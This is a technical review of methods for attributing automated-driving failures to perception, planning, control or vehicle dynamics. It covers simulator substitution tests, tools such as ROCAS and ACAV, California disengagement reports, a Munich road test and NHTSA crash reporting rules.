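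### Substituting one component at a time

A substitution test reruns the whole failure with one component replaced by a perfect or recorded version. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The test replaces a component's output instead of deleting it, because other components need it as input. The simulator has the true position of every object and the future path of every other road user, so it can supply the outputs of perception, localization and prediction. It replaces the control component by moving the car exactly along the planned path.

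Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute, so Wan and colleagues test the planner by elimination. They replace all the other components and rerun the drive. If the car still breaks a rule, they blame the planner. If it doesn't, they replace the other components one at a time until a replacement prevents the violation.

They then look for the most useful message to show a developer. For perception and the other non-planning components, this is the last message at which switching to correct output would still have prevented the violation. For planning, it is the first planned path that breaks a driving rule. They treat planning differently because a detector can safely miss a distant object if it detects the object later, whereas a planner that reacts too late has no safe path left. This is a sensible choice for debugging, but it defines the time of "the cause" differently for different components.

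The method identified the right component for all eight real Apollo bugs, but seven of them were planning bugs, so a program that always answered "planning" would have been right about seven. The method also identified the right component for every deliberately inserted fault, across all five components, which is stronger evidence of its accuracy.

The control substitute, which moves the car directly along its planned path, removes both mistakes in the control software and surprises in the car's physical response. If the violation disappears, either could be the cause, so this test alone can't identify a dynamics error. A cleaner test would keep the original controller and change only the simulated vehicle, so that its response matches the assumptions built into the controller.

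Wan and colleagues also assume that only one component is at fault. They argue that if a bug shows up less than once in 18,000 miles, the chance of two independent bugs causing the same violation is negligible. But two errors may not be independent, since a single condition such as rain can cause both.

Other road users are harder to replay than software. In these tests they follow fixed paths whatever the car does. If another car had been following 10 metres behind the one in the invented crash, the corrected planner would make the front car brake 10 metres earlier and the follower would run into the back of it, though a real driver might have braked. Replay can also make a dangerous correction look safe, because a cyclist who swerved to avoid the car in the recording will swerve again whatever the corrected car does.

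Simulated drivers who react would solve this, but the answer would then depend on their programming. Recorded paths are most reliable for the first second or so after a change, before other people could have responded. Beyond that, investigators should try several models of driver behaviour and report how often the failure disappears under each.

Reruns also vary by chance, because messages inside the software arrive at slightly different times. If a failure recurs in only half of all reruns, a useless correction will still be followed by three clean runs in a row one time in eight. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats the replay several times and scores the correction by the share of runs that succeed. It deals with software agents, but the same method would carry over to robots.

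### Tools that automate the analysis

ROCAS and ACAV are programs that search for the causes of simulated driving accidents. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) starts with the surroundings. It replays the recorded paths in a simulator and looks for the smallest change to other vehicles, objects or weather that prevents the accident. This gives two similar runs, one with the accident and one without. It compares the messages that the software modules exchanged in each run and picks the module that diverged earliest along a chain leading to the car's controls. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The car must still drive almost as it did originally until just before the accident, since otherwise leaving it parked would always count as a solution.

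In one case, a driving program called LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked a little like a red light. LAV estimated a probability of about 0.2 that it should brake, and its threshold for braking was 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold prevented the stop. Feng and colleagues classify this as a perception case, but it could as easily be classified as a decision error, because the vision network gave braking a low probability and the program braked hard anyway.

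ROCAS was applied to 144 accidents, grouped into 12 types, and found a responsible setting for ten of the types. If each accident is given the label of its type, 89 belong to planning, 41 to prediction, 14 to perception and none to control. These shares are weak evidence about accidents on real roads, because the 144 accidents came from programs that search for failures in simulation.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Seven of the 14 perception accidents belong to the two types for which ROCAS found no setting. In one of those types, other vehicles hit the car from the side or from behind while it was stationary, and it's hard to see what the car had misperceived. The label probably arose because the search moves another vehicle, which changes the perception messages first even when perception is working properly. In another type, the car hit a large truck that was drifting on wet ground.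 Feng and colleagues put these accidents under planning because a larger safety margin prevented them. ROCAS varies the surroundings and the software settings but not the car's own physics, so it could never identify weak brakes as the cause.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) works from the recording of an accident and needs no rerun. It first cuts out the stretches that don't matter, which removed 62 per cent of the frames in tests. For each remaining dangerous moment, it checks whether the software wrongly ignored the other vehicle or forecast the wrong path for it, judging by where that vehicle actually went. If the forecasts were right, it checks whether the planner chose a bad manoeuvre, such as overtaking at a junction, or a bad speed. If the plan was safe, it checks whether the car failed to follow it.

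ACAV found causes in 103 of 110 accidents, usually more than one in each:

| Cause | Accidents, out of 103 |
|---|---|
| Wrongly ignored another road user | 26 |
| Wrong forecast of a path | 51 |
| Wrong manoeuvre | 17 |
| Wrong speed plan | 67 |
| Car out of control | 103 |

These add up to 264, so they aren't shares of accidents. The last row is weaker evidence for dynamics errors than it looks, because Sun and colleagues explain that every accident in the set happened in rain or snow, and because the row covers any departure from the plan, which could come from the control software as well as from a skid. ACAV has no perception category, so this table can't show whether perception or dynamics matters more. ACAV's forecast check is also stricter than the rule adopted earlier, which didn't count a forecast as an error if it gave a sensible weight to what happened.

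In a second test, the researchers inserted faults into Apollo and asked for a single main cause. This time they used a different rule, choosing the cause that lasted much longer than the others. ACAV was right in 96 per cent of 281 accidents with prediction faults and 86 per cent of 925 with planning faults. Duration worked for these faults, which were always switched on, but it would work less well for a skid that lasts half a second.

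Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reject blaming the first module that behaves abnormally. Their program, HINT, uses language models to classify each abnormality as a source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier fault, an attempt to compensate for one, or irrelevant. It found the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs and did better than ACAV. When it was wrong, it mostly confused neighbouring modules, especially when an upstream fault first became visible in planning or control. This test also included no perception faults.

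Tools like ROCAS need a scenario that a simulator can rerun, but many incidents come only with a log. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a diagnosis method for heavy vehicles that works from the log alone. It also cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, where failures often involved several communicating components even though the repair changed a single file. A fix in one component is therefore weak evidence that the failure involved only that component.

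### Agreement between annotators

Researchers can score these tools only if they know the right answer, and for real incidents people have to supply it. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, two experienced developers read the logs to confirm that each known fault had triggered the failure, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Sun and colleagues checked ACAV's 103 reports by replaying the recordings. Checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one, but a plausible report may sway the reader.

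A fairer test would give two annotators the same logs without showing them the tool's answer, then separately measure their agreement on the events (which errors occurred, when each began and whether the robot recovered) and on the cause. If they disagree about the events, they need better logs. Even if they agree on all four errors in the invented crash, they can still name different causes because one uses the earliest-error rule and the other the last-error rule. In that case they need a clearer codebook.

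Small measurement differences can also change the answer. In the invented crash, the corrected planner stops the car only half a metre from the van. If two annotators' corrected positions for the van differ by a metre, one may find that the planner caused the crash and the other that no single component did. Annotators should record the margin along with the answer.

### Failures between perception and planning

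Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found crashes that don't fit a single label. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other vehicles, and varied the weather and traffic. They counted a failure whenever the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, which happened in about one simulation in 10,000. Each simulation lasted 10 seconds at roughly 20 metres per second, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles.

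OpenPilot's failures clustered in direct sunlight and heavy rain, which at first suggested a fault in the vision system. Norden and colleagues then examined the internal output from a crash in which the sun blinded the camera. The vision system's output correctly showed that the position of the car ahead had become very uncertain. The planner received an estimated position that had shifted well forward, and made a plan that was safe for that position but did not allow for the uncertainty. OpenPilot accelerated into the other car. The researchers conclude that neither system failed catastrophically, and that testing either one in isolation would not have revealed the problem.

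Under the definitions used here, the wrong position is a perception error, and ignoring the reported uncertainty is a decision error. Either a clear view or a more cautious planner would probably have prevented the crash. Wan and colleagues' procedure would identify only one of the two errors, and which one depends on the order of the substitutions. It would first give the planner perfect perception. Since the crash would no longer occur, it would rule out the planner and then attribute the crash to perception.

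The failure rate in the OpenPilot study is out of date because it describes software from 2019. The simulation also had no radar, although most cars with OpenPilot used one. Later work shows that radar doesn't remove this kind of problem. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated OpenPilot collision with a cycle 2.9 metres ahead. The radar put the cycle at 3.9 metres, which was nearly right, while the camera put it at 11.8 metres with low confidence. The rule for combining the sensors required a confident camera reading except at low speed, so the system registered nothing ahead and did not slow down. Even a perfect radar reading would not have helped, because the rule would have discarded it.

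### Dividing a joint effect

When two sources of error make each other worse, researchers can measure the joint effect by switching each one on and off. They run the same policy in four versions of a simulator: with accurate perception and the expected dynamics, with only the real perception errors, with only the real dynamics, and with both. The policy has to stay fixed, because retraining it in each version would let it learn to tolerate the errors, which answers a different question. Suppose the failure rates are these:

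| | Expected dynamics | Real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate perception** | 2% | 5% |
| **Real perception errors** | 6% | 20% |

Perception errors alone add 4 points to the 2 per cent base, and real dynamics alone add 3. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 9 per cent. It is 20, and the difference is the interaction:

20 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 11 points

Multiplying the effects doesn't explain it either. Perception errors triple the base rate and real dynamics multiply it by 2.5, which together would give 15 per cent.

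The two sources together add 18 points. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages what each source adds over every order of switching them on. Perception adds 4 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, while dynamics adds 3 if first and 14 if second.

Perception: ½ × [(6 − 2) + (20 − 5)] = 9.5 points

Dynamics: ½ × [(5 − 2) + (20 − 6)] = 8.5 points

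The shares add up to 18. With two sources, each share is the source's separate effect plus half of the interaction. The equal split is a convention, and others are possible.

With a single-cause label, coders have to assign the whole interaction to either perception or dynamics. For the same robot and the same failures, perception gets 15 of the 18 added points (83 per cent) if coders always choose perception when both errors are present, but only 4 (22 per cent) if they always choose dynamics.

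The label would also mislead anyone planning repairs. Fixing perception alone lowers the failure rate from 20 to 5 per cent, and fixing dynamics alone lowers it to 6 per cent. Either repair removes most of the failures, so a team could reasonably pick the cheaper one. The Shapley shares don't show this either. A reader who took perception's 9.5-point share as the benefit of fixing perception alone would underestimate that benefit by 5.5 points. Researchers should therefore publish all four failure rates and include the shares only as a summary.

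They also need enough runs. With 100 independent runs in each of the four versions, the 95 per cent interval around the 11-point interaction is about 1 to 21 points. With 1,000 runs in each, it narrows to about 8 to 14.

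## Counting causes in disengagement reports and instrumented road tests

Replay and substitution tests need logs or a simulator, but for most road testing the only public evidence has been a short description that the company files for each disengagement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began collecting these descriptions in 2014. Researchers have sorted them by cause several times, and attribute from 10 to 44 per cent of disengagements to perception. Much of that spread comes from differences in which reports they excluded and how they defined their categories.

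### What California required, and what replaced it

California required companies with a testing permit to report every year on their driving on public roads. The rule covered automation at Level 3 or above on the industry's six-level scale, meaning systems that can do all the driving in at least some conditions. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it did not cover simulation, private roads, other states, or driving under a deployment permit. A fleet therefore dropped out of these records when it moved from testing to commercial service.

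Each report gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, and who started the disengagement. The cause went into a free-text field, and the DMV supplied no list of causes. Khan and colleagues found that safety drivers described the cause by answering their company's prompts, some of which changed between 2022 and 2023. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) instead describes the reports as error logs combined with the manufacturer's later analysis. Both accounts may be right for different companies. A reader can't tell whether "perception issue" is a driver's guess or an engineer's finding.

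Companies also used their own definitions of a reportable takeover. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and disregarded cases where the outcome would have been harmless. A company that reports every takeover will have a longer list with more harmless events.

Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the newest reporting year, which ran from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. The DMV's announcement gives neither the total number of disengagements nor a breakdown of their causes. The department cautioned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

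That was the last full year under the old rules. On 28 April 2026 the state approved regulations that end disengagement reporting, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department had accepted the industry's argument that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the new rules, companies that test with a driver must report monthly, and must include only takeovers in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The DMV defines this as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies have 120 days from the effective date to prepare, so the new reports could not have started before late August 2026.

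On the new form, companies choose a cause from a list: a type of software issue, a type of hardware issue, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, or collisions. Most of these categories identify where a problem started rather than how it entered the control loop. A company could record both a missed pedestrian and a badly tuned steering controller as software issues, and slippery roads and traffic jams fall in the same category. Companies must also add a plain-language description, which may supply the missing detail.

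The word "malfunction" is a bigger worry. A detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian has not obviously malfunctioned, so a company that reads the rule narrowly could leave the case out.

Companies must also report hard braking, including the type of object that triggered it and the highest braking rate. They don't have to report the braking rate that the software commanded, so these reports can't establish a dynamics error either.

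### What the published shares are shares of

Banerjee and colleagues studied the first disengagement reports, from September 2014 to November 2016. Twelve companies had driven 1,116,605 miles and reported 5,328 disengagements. The researchers used a program to match keywords in the descriptions to causes. They attributed about 44 per cent of the disengagements to perception, 20 per cent to planning and control, and 33.6 per cent to computing hardware and software.

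These percentages appear to describe about a quarter of the reported disengagements, although the paper presents them as shares of the total. Its breakdown by company covers only Delphi, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Waymo, and omits Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which reported 3,427 disengagements between them. The researchers excluded Tesla because 98 per cent of its entries had no identifiable cause. The remaining four companies in the breakdown reported 1,431 disengagements. Applying each company's percentages to its own total gives 610 perception cases (43 per cent), 311 planning and control cases (22 per cent) and 474 system cases (33 per cent), which is close to the published result.

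The perception category is also broad. Banerjee and colleagues include undetected construction zones, cyclists, rain and sun glare, on the grounds that the car has to interpret all of these from sensor data. They give Waymo's stock phrase "a recklessly behaving road user" as an example of an external cause. Under the codebook set out earlier, the route in such a case may be "none", because the car may have seen the other driver correctly.

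Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) covered a longer period, from September 2014 to November 2018, and started with 159,840 disengagements. According to Khan and colleagues, the study dropped about 147,000 reports from two companies because they described every driver takeover as "operator takeover". Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, identify the companies as Apple and Uber. Boggs and colleagues also dropped planned tests, events in parking facilities, events outside the car's intended operating conditions, and reports where they could not determine the cause or the initiator. That left 5,731 cases, or 3.6 per cent of the original total.

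They attributed 35 per cent of those 5,731 to planning, 26 per cent to hardware and software, 21 per cent to perception, 12 per cent to the environment and other road users, and 7 per cent to control. The perception figure covers only disengagements with informative reports. Dropping the others was reasonable, but they may differ from the cases that remained.

Filtering reports by length can also remove useful entries. Zhang, Yang and Zhou analysed 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020, after excluding those from Apple and Uber and any with a description shorter than five words. The length rule would exclude Tesla's "Follower Output Invalid", which is more specific than many longer entries because it apparently concerns the component that sends commands to the steering and brakes.

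Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, kept the uninformative reports. Of the 39,273 disengagements they counted from 2018 to 2022, 38.6 per cent fell into a class called "operator takeover", which records that the operator took over but not why. Planning accounted for 17.4 per cent, the environment and other road users for 16.2, control for 15.9, perception for 9.7, and hardware and software for 2.2. Without the "operator takeover" class, control rises to 26 per cent and perception to 16. Control exceeds perception either way, whereas Boggs and colleagues, using the same five named causes, attributed three times as many disengagements to perception as to control. One likely reason is that different companies dominate the two datasets. Toyota Research Institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61 per cent of the reports that Kohanpour and colleagues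 counted.

Fu and colleagues examined more than 2,500 reports from 2021 and separated functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken, from faults. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, 69 per cent were insufficiencies, 14 per cent were faults, 9 per cent had an unclear cause, and 8 per cent were out of scope because the system had correctly handed over control by itself without creating a hazard. An event counted as a fault only if the report clearly claimed one, so faults that a company described vaguely would be missing from the 14 per cent. If the new California rule covers only faults, it will miss most of what companies used to report.

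The same study put 50 per cent of the wrong outputs under "world model", 43 per cent under motion plans, 6 per cent under traffic rules and 1 per cent under operating conditions. The "world model" figure includes wrong forecasts and maps but leaves out misread traffic lights, which it counted under traffic rules, so it isn't the share of errors caused by perception.

In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) used a program to group the 2023 reports by their wording. The 6,584 reports contained only 312 different descriptions. One of the eight groups held 3,566 reports, more than half the total, and Ward attributed 1,926 of these to wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan. That is 29 per cent of the year's reports, but the category combines an error in prediction with an error in planning. Some wording also describes something other than a cause. In one group,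 the most common words describe the driver pressing a pedal, which is how the driver took over. For these reasons, Ward's groups can't be used to calculate the share of the year's disengagements caused by perception errors.

Khan and colleagues had 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023, of which 14,617 included a cause. The table compares their shares for each cause with those from the other studies that separate perception from planning and control.

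| Study | Reports from | Cases behind the shares | Perception | Planning | Control | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2014–16 | Apparently 1,431 | 44% | 20%, with control | Included in planning | Computing system, 34% |
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–18 | 5,731 | 21% | 35% | 7% | Hardware and software, 26% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2018–22 | 39,273 | 10% | 17% | 16% | Operator takeover, 39% |
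| Khan and colleagues | 2022–23 | 14,617 | 17% | 21% | 11% | Prediction, 24% |

The studies cover different companies and use different exclusions and categories, so the fall in perception's share from the first row to the third does not show that perception improved.

### Regrouping one set of figures

Even within a single study, whether sensing or physical response accounts for the larger share can depend on how the categories are grouped. In Khan and colleagues' combined figures, perception accounts for 17 per cent and control for 11. Localization accounts for another 9 per cent, and a wrong position estimate is a perception error under the definitions used here, which brings sensing to 26 per cent. Prediction accounts for a further 24 per cent and, as discussed earlier, could be counted on either side. Adding it to control gives 35 per cent, while a reader who follows Fu and colleagues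 would add it to sensing.

| Grouping | Sensing side | Response side |
|---|---|---|
| Perception against control | 17% | 11% |
| Localization added to perception | 26% | 11% |
| Localization added to perception, prediction added to control | 26% | 35% |
| Localization and prediction both added to perception | 50% | 11% |

Planning, system trouble and outside factors, which together make up the remaining 39 per cent, are in neither column.

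The control category also includes software mistakes, so none of the figures in the right-hand column is a share of dynamics errors. Of the 588 control reports from 2022, 233 concerned lane keeping, 67 braking and only 5 steering.

The prediction figure is also weak because nearly all of it comes from Apple. Prediction made up 25 per cent of Apple's 5,982 reports in 2022 and 60 per cent of its 3,194 in 2023. That is about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports that all companies filed. Without Apple, prediction's share of all reports would fall from 24 per cent to about 2 per cent. Ward's count of 1,926 wrong predictions probably consists mostly of the same Apple reports, since Apple filed about 1,900 prediction reports in 2023. The finding that prediction was the leading cause of disengagements in California therefore depends on how Apple described its own disengagements.

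### When the testers change

The share of reports attributed to control rose from 6 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. (A more detailed table in the same study gives 7 per cent for 2022.) The mix of companies also changed, so the rise may not mean that cars had become much worse at carrying out their plans. Apple's share of all reports fell from 73 to 49 per cent, some companies left, and new ones joined.

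The share of reports about a given cause can rise because the mix of companies filing them changes, even if the cars stay the same. Suppose company A files 900 reports, 5 per cent of them about control, and company B files 100, half of them about control. The combined share is 9.5 per cent. If A files only 400 the next year and nothing else changes, the combined share rises to 14 per cent.

Waymo is the only company for which Khan and colleagues show a large control share in both years. That share hardly changed, from 54 per cent of 163 reports in 2022 to 51 per cent of 212 in 2023.

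Shares also shifted within companies. Apple's planning share fell from 32 to 8 per cent while its prediction share rose from 25 to 60 per cent. A change in wording is at least as plausible an explanation as its cars becoming better at planning and worse at prediction. A wrong forecast usually leads to a bad plan, so a driver could file the same event under either heading, and a new prompt could easily change which one the driver chooses.

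Counting each distinct description once, however often a company repeated it, reduces Apple's influence. It also moves control ahead of perception, largely because control descriptions jumped in 2023 with Bosch's reports. Across both years, control accounts for about 20 per cent of distinct descriptions and perception for about 15 per cent. The share attributed to outside factors, such as badly behaved road users, changes even more. In 2022 these factors made up 18 per cent of distinct descriptions but only 2 per cent of reports.

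Counting reports gives the most weight to the company that files most often, while counting descriptions gives the most weight to the company that varies its wording most. Calculating shares separately for each company would avoid both problems, but for most companies the shares would be based on small numbers.

### The Munich road test

A team at the Technical University of Munich had access to the logs, which the studies of California reports lacked. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen van with cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving program. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a suburban route of up to 9.9 kilometres, with city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. It drove itself for 236 kilometres in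 378 minutes. People took control 30 times, or about once every 8 kilometres.

The team recorded the main inputs and outputs of each software module. After the trips, an expert reviewed every disengagement, traced the chain of events and chose one primary cause. The last column below uses this report's definitions.

| Cause in the study | Disengagements | What happened | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
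| Perception | 12 | Eight lost objects, four misread traffic lights | Perception |
| Planning | 8 | Six blocked lanes, two hidden vehicles | Decision |
| Over-cautious driver | 6 | The system was driving safely and legally | None |
| Hardware | 3 | The van lost the link to its controls | Dynamics |
| Localization | 1 | The position estimate drifted by about 2 metres | Perception |
| Control | 0 | – | – |

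In the eight object cases, the software lost track of an object that was still there. In one, the van lost track of a bus directly ahead, and the planner accelerated into the space the bus was occupying. The software also mistook a red light for one that was green or off three times, and once failed to detect a green light.

Six of the planning cases happened in the last part of the route, where stationary vehicles blocked the lane. The van stopped safely behind them and stayed there, because the planner couldn't tell a parked car from one waiting in a queue. In the other two planning cases, another vehicle hid the danger. In the example Seegert and colleagues describe, the van was turning left across traffic when an oncoming car appeared from behind a bus, too late for the van to respond. They blame the planner, since the sensors had detected everything visible. That agrees with the earlier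 ruling on occluded cars. The team had switched off Autoware's own modules for such situations because they were inadequate for this route. One of those modules handles only hidden pedestrians.

The study attributed no disengagements to control, but the van did not always respond as expected. In two of the hardware cases, the link between the software and the vehicle failed during a steering manoeuvre, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In the third, the link failed while the van was waiting at a traffic light, and only a complete restart could restore it. A lost link to the controls is a dynamics error caused by a fault inside the machine, like the broken actuator link discussed earlier. On that reading, 3 of the 30 disengagements, or 10 per cent, were dynamics errors.

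The count also gives a van stuck behind a parked car the same weight as a van heading off the road. Two of the three dynamics errors were near-collisions, while none of the six blocked-lane cases put anyone in danger, so weighting the cases by danger would change the shares considerably.

### How much 30 disengagements can show

Perception caused 12 of the 30 disengagements, or 40 per cent. With so few cases, the long-run share could be much lower or higher. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives

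( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p = 0.4, n = 30 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The result is about 25 to 58 per cent. The same formula gives 0 to 11 per cent for control, so the zero is compatible with the 11 per cent in Khan and colleagues' data. For the three hardware cases it gives about 3 to 26 per cent.

The ranking of perception and planning is also uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time if the two causes were equally likely.

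These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume independent events. The van drove the same route 26 times and got stuck behind stationary vehicles in the same final segment six times. If the street had been clear that week, planning might have caused 2 cases instead of 8, and perception's share would have been 50 per cent. The team also left out two trips because it already knew that the lidar-based object detection was not working. That makes sense when testing the software at its normal standard, but it removes trips on which perception had failed.

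The test conditions may explain why so few problems came from the vehicles' physical response. The weather was never worse than light rain during the disengagements. Ice or heavy rain would have tested the tyres and brakes harder, but also the sensors.

Seegert and colleagues write that their proportions roughly match the wider trends reported by Boggs, Kohanpour and Ward, but the match is poor for perception. Perception was a much more common cause than planning in the Munich study, while Boggs and colleagues and Kohanpour and colleagues both found planning more common. The difference could be due to the software, the route or the small sample, but it could also be due to what an investigator finds by examining the logs.

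### Precautionary takeovers and missing logs

Human drivers started 89 per cent of the disengagements reported in California in 2022 and 84 per cent in 2023. Khan and colleagues note that companies told their drivers to take over if they had any doubt about safety. This is good practice on a public road, but it means the reports include many disengagements in which the car may have made no error.

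The Munich logs give a rough idea of how much drivers' reports could overstate perception errors. The later analysis found that six of the 30 takeovers, or 20 per cent, were unnecessary. Five of the six happened as the van approached an object it had already detected, and Seegert and colleagues think the drivers probably doubted its perception. If those drivers had filled in a California report, they might well have written that the van had failed to detect the object. The share of takeovers attributed to perception would then have been 57 per cent (17 of 30) instead of 40 per cent.

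That calculation is speculative, and the 20 per cent may not apply to other fleets. A driver who trusts the system more will take over less often and may wait too long to do so. Drivers' reports are probably biased towards blaming perception. A driver can see an obstacle ahead but can't see whether the software has detected it, so "it didn't see the car" is a natural explanation for late braking. A late plan or weak brakes would look much the same from the driver's seat.

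The Munich team could not determine from the logs whether the drifting position came from a bad sensor measurement or from bad processing of a good one. They suspected a satellite-positioning failure mainly because the problem occurred only once. The classification also depended on one expert's judgement, without interviews with the drivers. Seegert and colleagues suggest recording the driver's comments at takeover, which would help separate a driver's unease from a real fault.

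Disengagement records of either kind also miss errors that nobody acted on. If a car loses track of a cyclist for a second and then finds it again, the driver may never know. Errors that end in a crash can appear in separate crash reports, which have their own rules and gaps.

### Claims the California reports can still support

The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen, because companies had little reason to invent reports of lost objects, missed traffic lights or frozen software. Khan and colleagues also drew 12 types of driving situation from the 2022 descriptions, including a vehicle running a red light and a lane blocked by construction. Engineers could use these as starting points for simulator tests, but they would have to supply most of the detail. Ward cites an earlier attempt to turn the reports into virtual tests, which found that many reports did not contain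 enough information to reconstruct the event.

Comparing one company's reports over time is more reliable than comparing different companies, provided that the company's prompts, reporting rule and test routes stayed the same. The comparison is worth making for Waymo, whose control share stayed steady, though outsiders can't check all of those conditions.

If their labels are right, the reports also set an upper limit on the share of dynamics errors. Even if every report that Khan and colleagues classified under control, system or outside factors was really a dynamics error, these would make up only about 30 per cent of the causes that companies named. This figure excludes errors in forecasting other road users, which are treated here as a separate route to failure. The limit is weak because slipping wheels can cause a wrong position estimate, and a driver may have blamed perception for a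 late stop that the brakes caused. It also depends heavily on Apple, which filed 62 per cent of the reports in those two years.

A share quoted from these reports should therefore come with its denominator and the name of the company that filed the most reports. For example, of the 14,617 California reports from 2022 and 2023 that named a cause, most of them from Apple, 17 per cent described a perception problem.

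## Reading crash reports, investigations and recalls

Crash records cover some of the failures that nobody caught in time, unlike disengagement reports, which mostly describe failures that a driver caught. In the United States, companies send crash reports to NHTSA under a Standing General Order first issued in 2021. The published reports describe the scene of a crash much better than its cause. Better evidence about causes comes from the few crashes that investigators studied with full logs and, to a lesser extent, from recalls.

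### What a federal crash report contains

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems (Level 3 and above) and to makers of Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

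The report is due within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes that led to a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something. A crash requires contact, so a car that skids across several lanes and stops without touching anything does not appear in the reports.

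NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the data dictionary for the previous version of the order, contains the lists companies choose from to report the type of road, the lighting, the weather, the object struck, and the other party's movement before the crash. The road surface can be recorded as dry, wet, or covered with snow, slush or ice. None of these fields records a failed component, so a reader can find crashes on wet roads but can't tell whether the tyres slipped, the rain hid something from a camera, or the wet road had nothing to do with the crash.

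Any explanation of the crash will be in the written narrative. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was inside its intended operating conditions. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that such redactions hide how crashes happened. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it must follow federal law on confidential business information, and it kept the order unchanged. If a company withholds the operating conditions, a coder may have to mark the origin of the failure as unknown.

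The reports are also early accounts. NHTSA estimates that each takes about two hours to prepare, including one hour of an engineer's time. It expects updates to only 4 per cent of the five-day reports on automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to send an update if it receives new information, but doesn't require it to look for any. A cause that engineers establish three months later may therefore reach the public file only if the company treats it as materially new.

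The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding crashes that deserve a closer look. It turned down proposals to collect total mileage, near misses and more detailed operating conditions, mostly because of the burden on companies. It leaves questions about causes to follow-up requests, so the largest crash dataset in the field can't show what share of crashes were caused by perception or dynamics errors.

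### Who hit whom

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated vehicles, including 2,810 five-day reports, and 3,704 on Level 2 vehicles. These planning estimates are not broken down by cause. The Level 2 figure depends on how much data each maker's cars transmit, since a maker without remote data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

Older California data show more about how the collisions began. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021, *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*) read 168 reports from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself before the crash or a disengagement. Sixty-two per cent were rear-end collisions, and 21 per cent were sideswipes. The automated car was standing still in 41 per cent of the crashes and slowing down in another 10 per cent. In the most typical sequence, the automated car stopped and a collision followed. Only 2 per cent of the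 crashes involved no other road user, which matters because loss of control often ends with a car hitting a barrier or leaving the road.

Of the 168 crashes, 41 involved a disengagement, and none of those disengagements came from a problem in the vehicle's own system. The Wilson interval for that share, calculated as for the Munich test, runs from 0 to about 9 per cent. System problems dominate in the disengagement studies, but those studies and the crash reports cover different events. A test driver who sees another car about to hit the vehicle will grab the wheel whatever the software is doing. In 68 per cent of the crash-linked disengagements, the collision was the next event.

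The figure of zero also depends on what companies chose to write. If the software detected a hazard late and the driver took over as a result, the company could truthfully report the takeover as a precaution by the driver.

An automated car may also have contributed to a crash in which it was hit from behind. In 2024 NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after its test vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the next year for unexpected hard braking. A table of collision types would list the two crashes as rear-end collisions in which a human failed to stop. If the software braked for an object that wasn't there, they would be coded as perception errors under the codebook.

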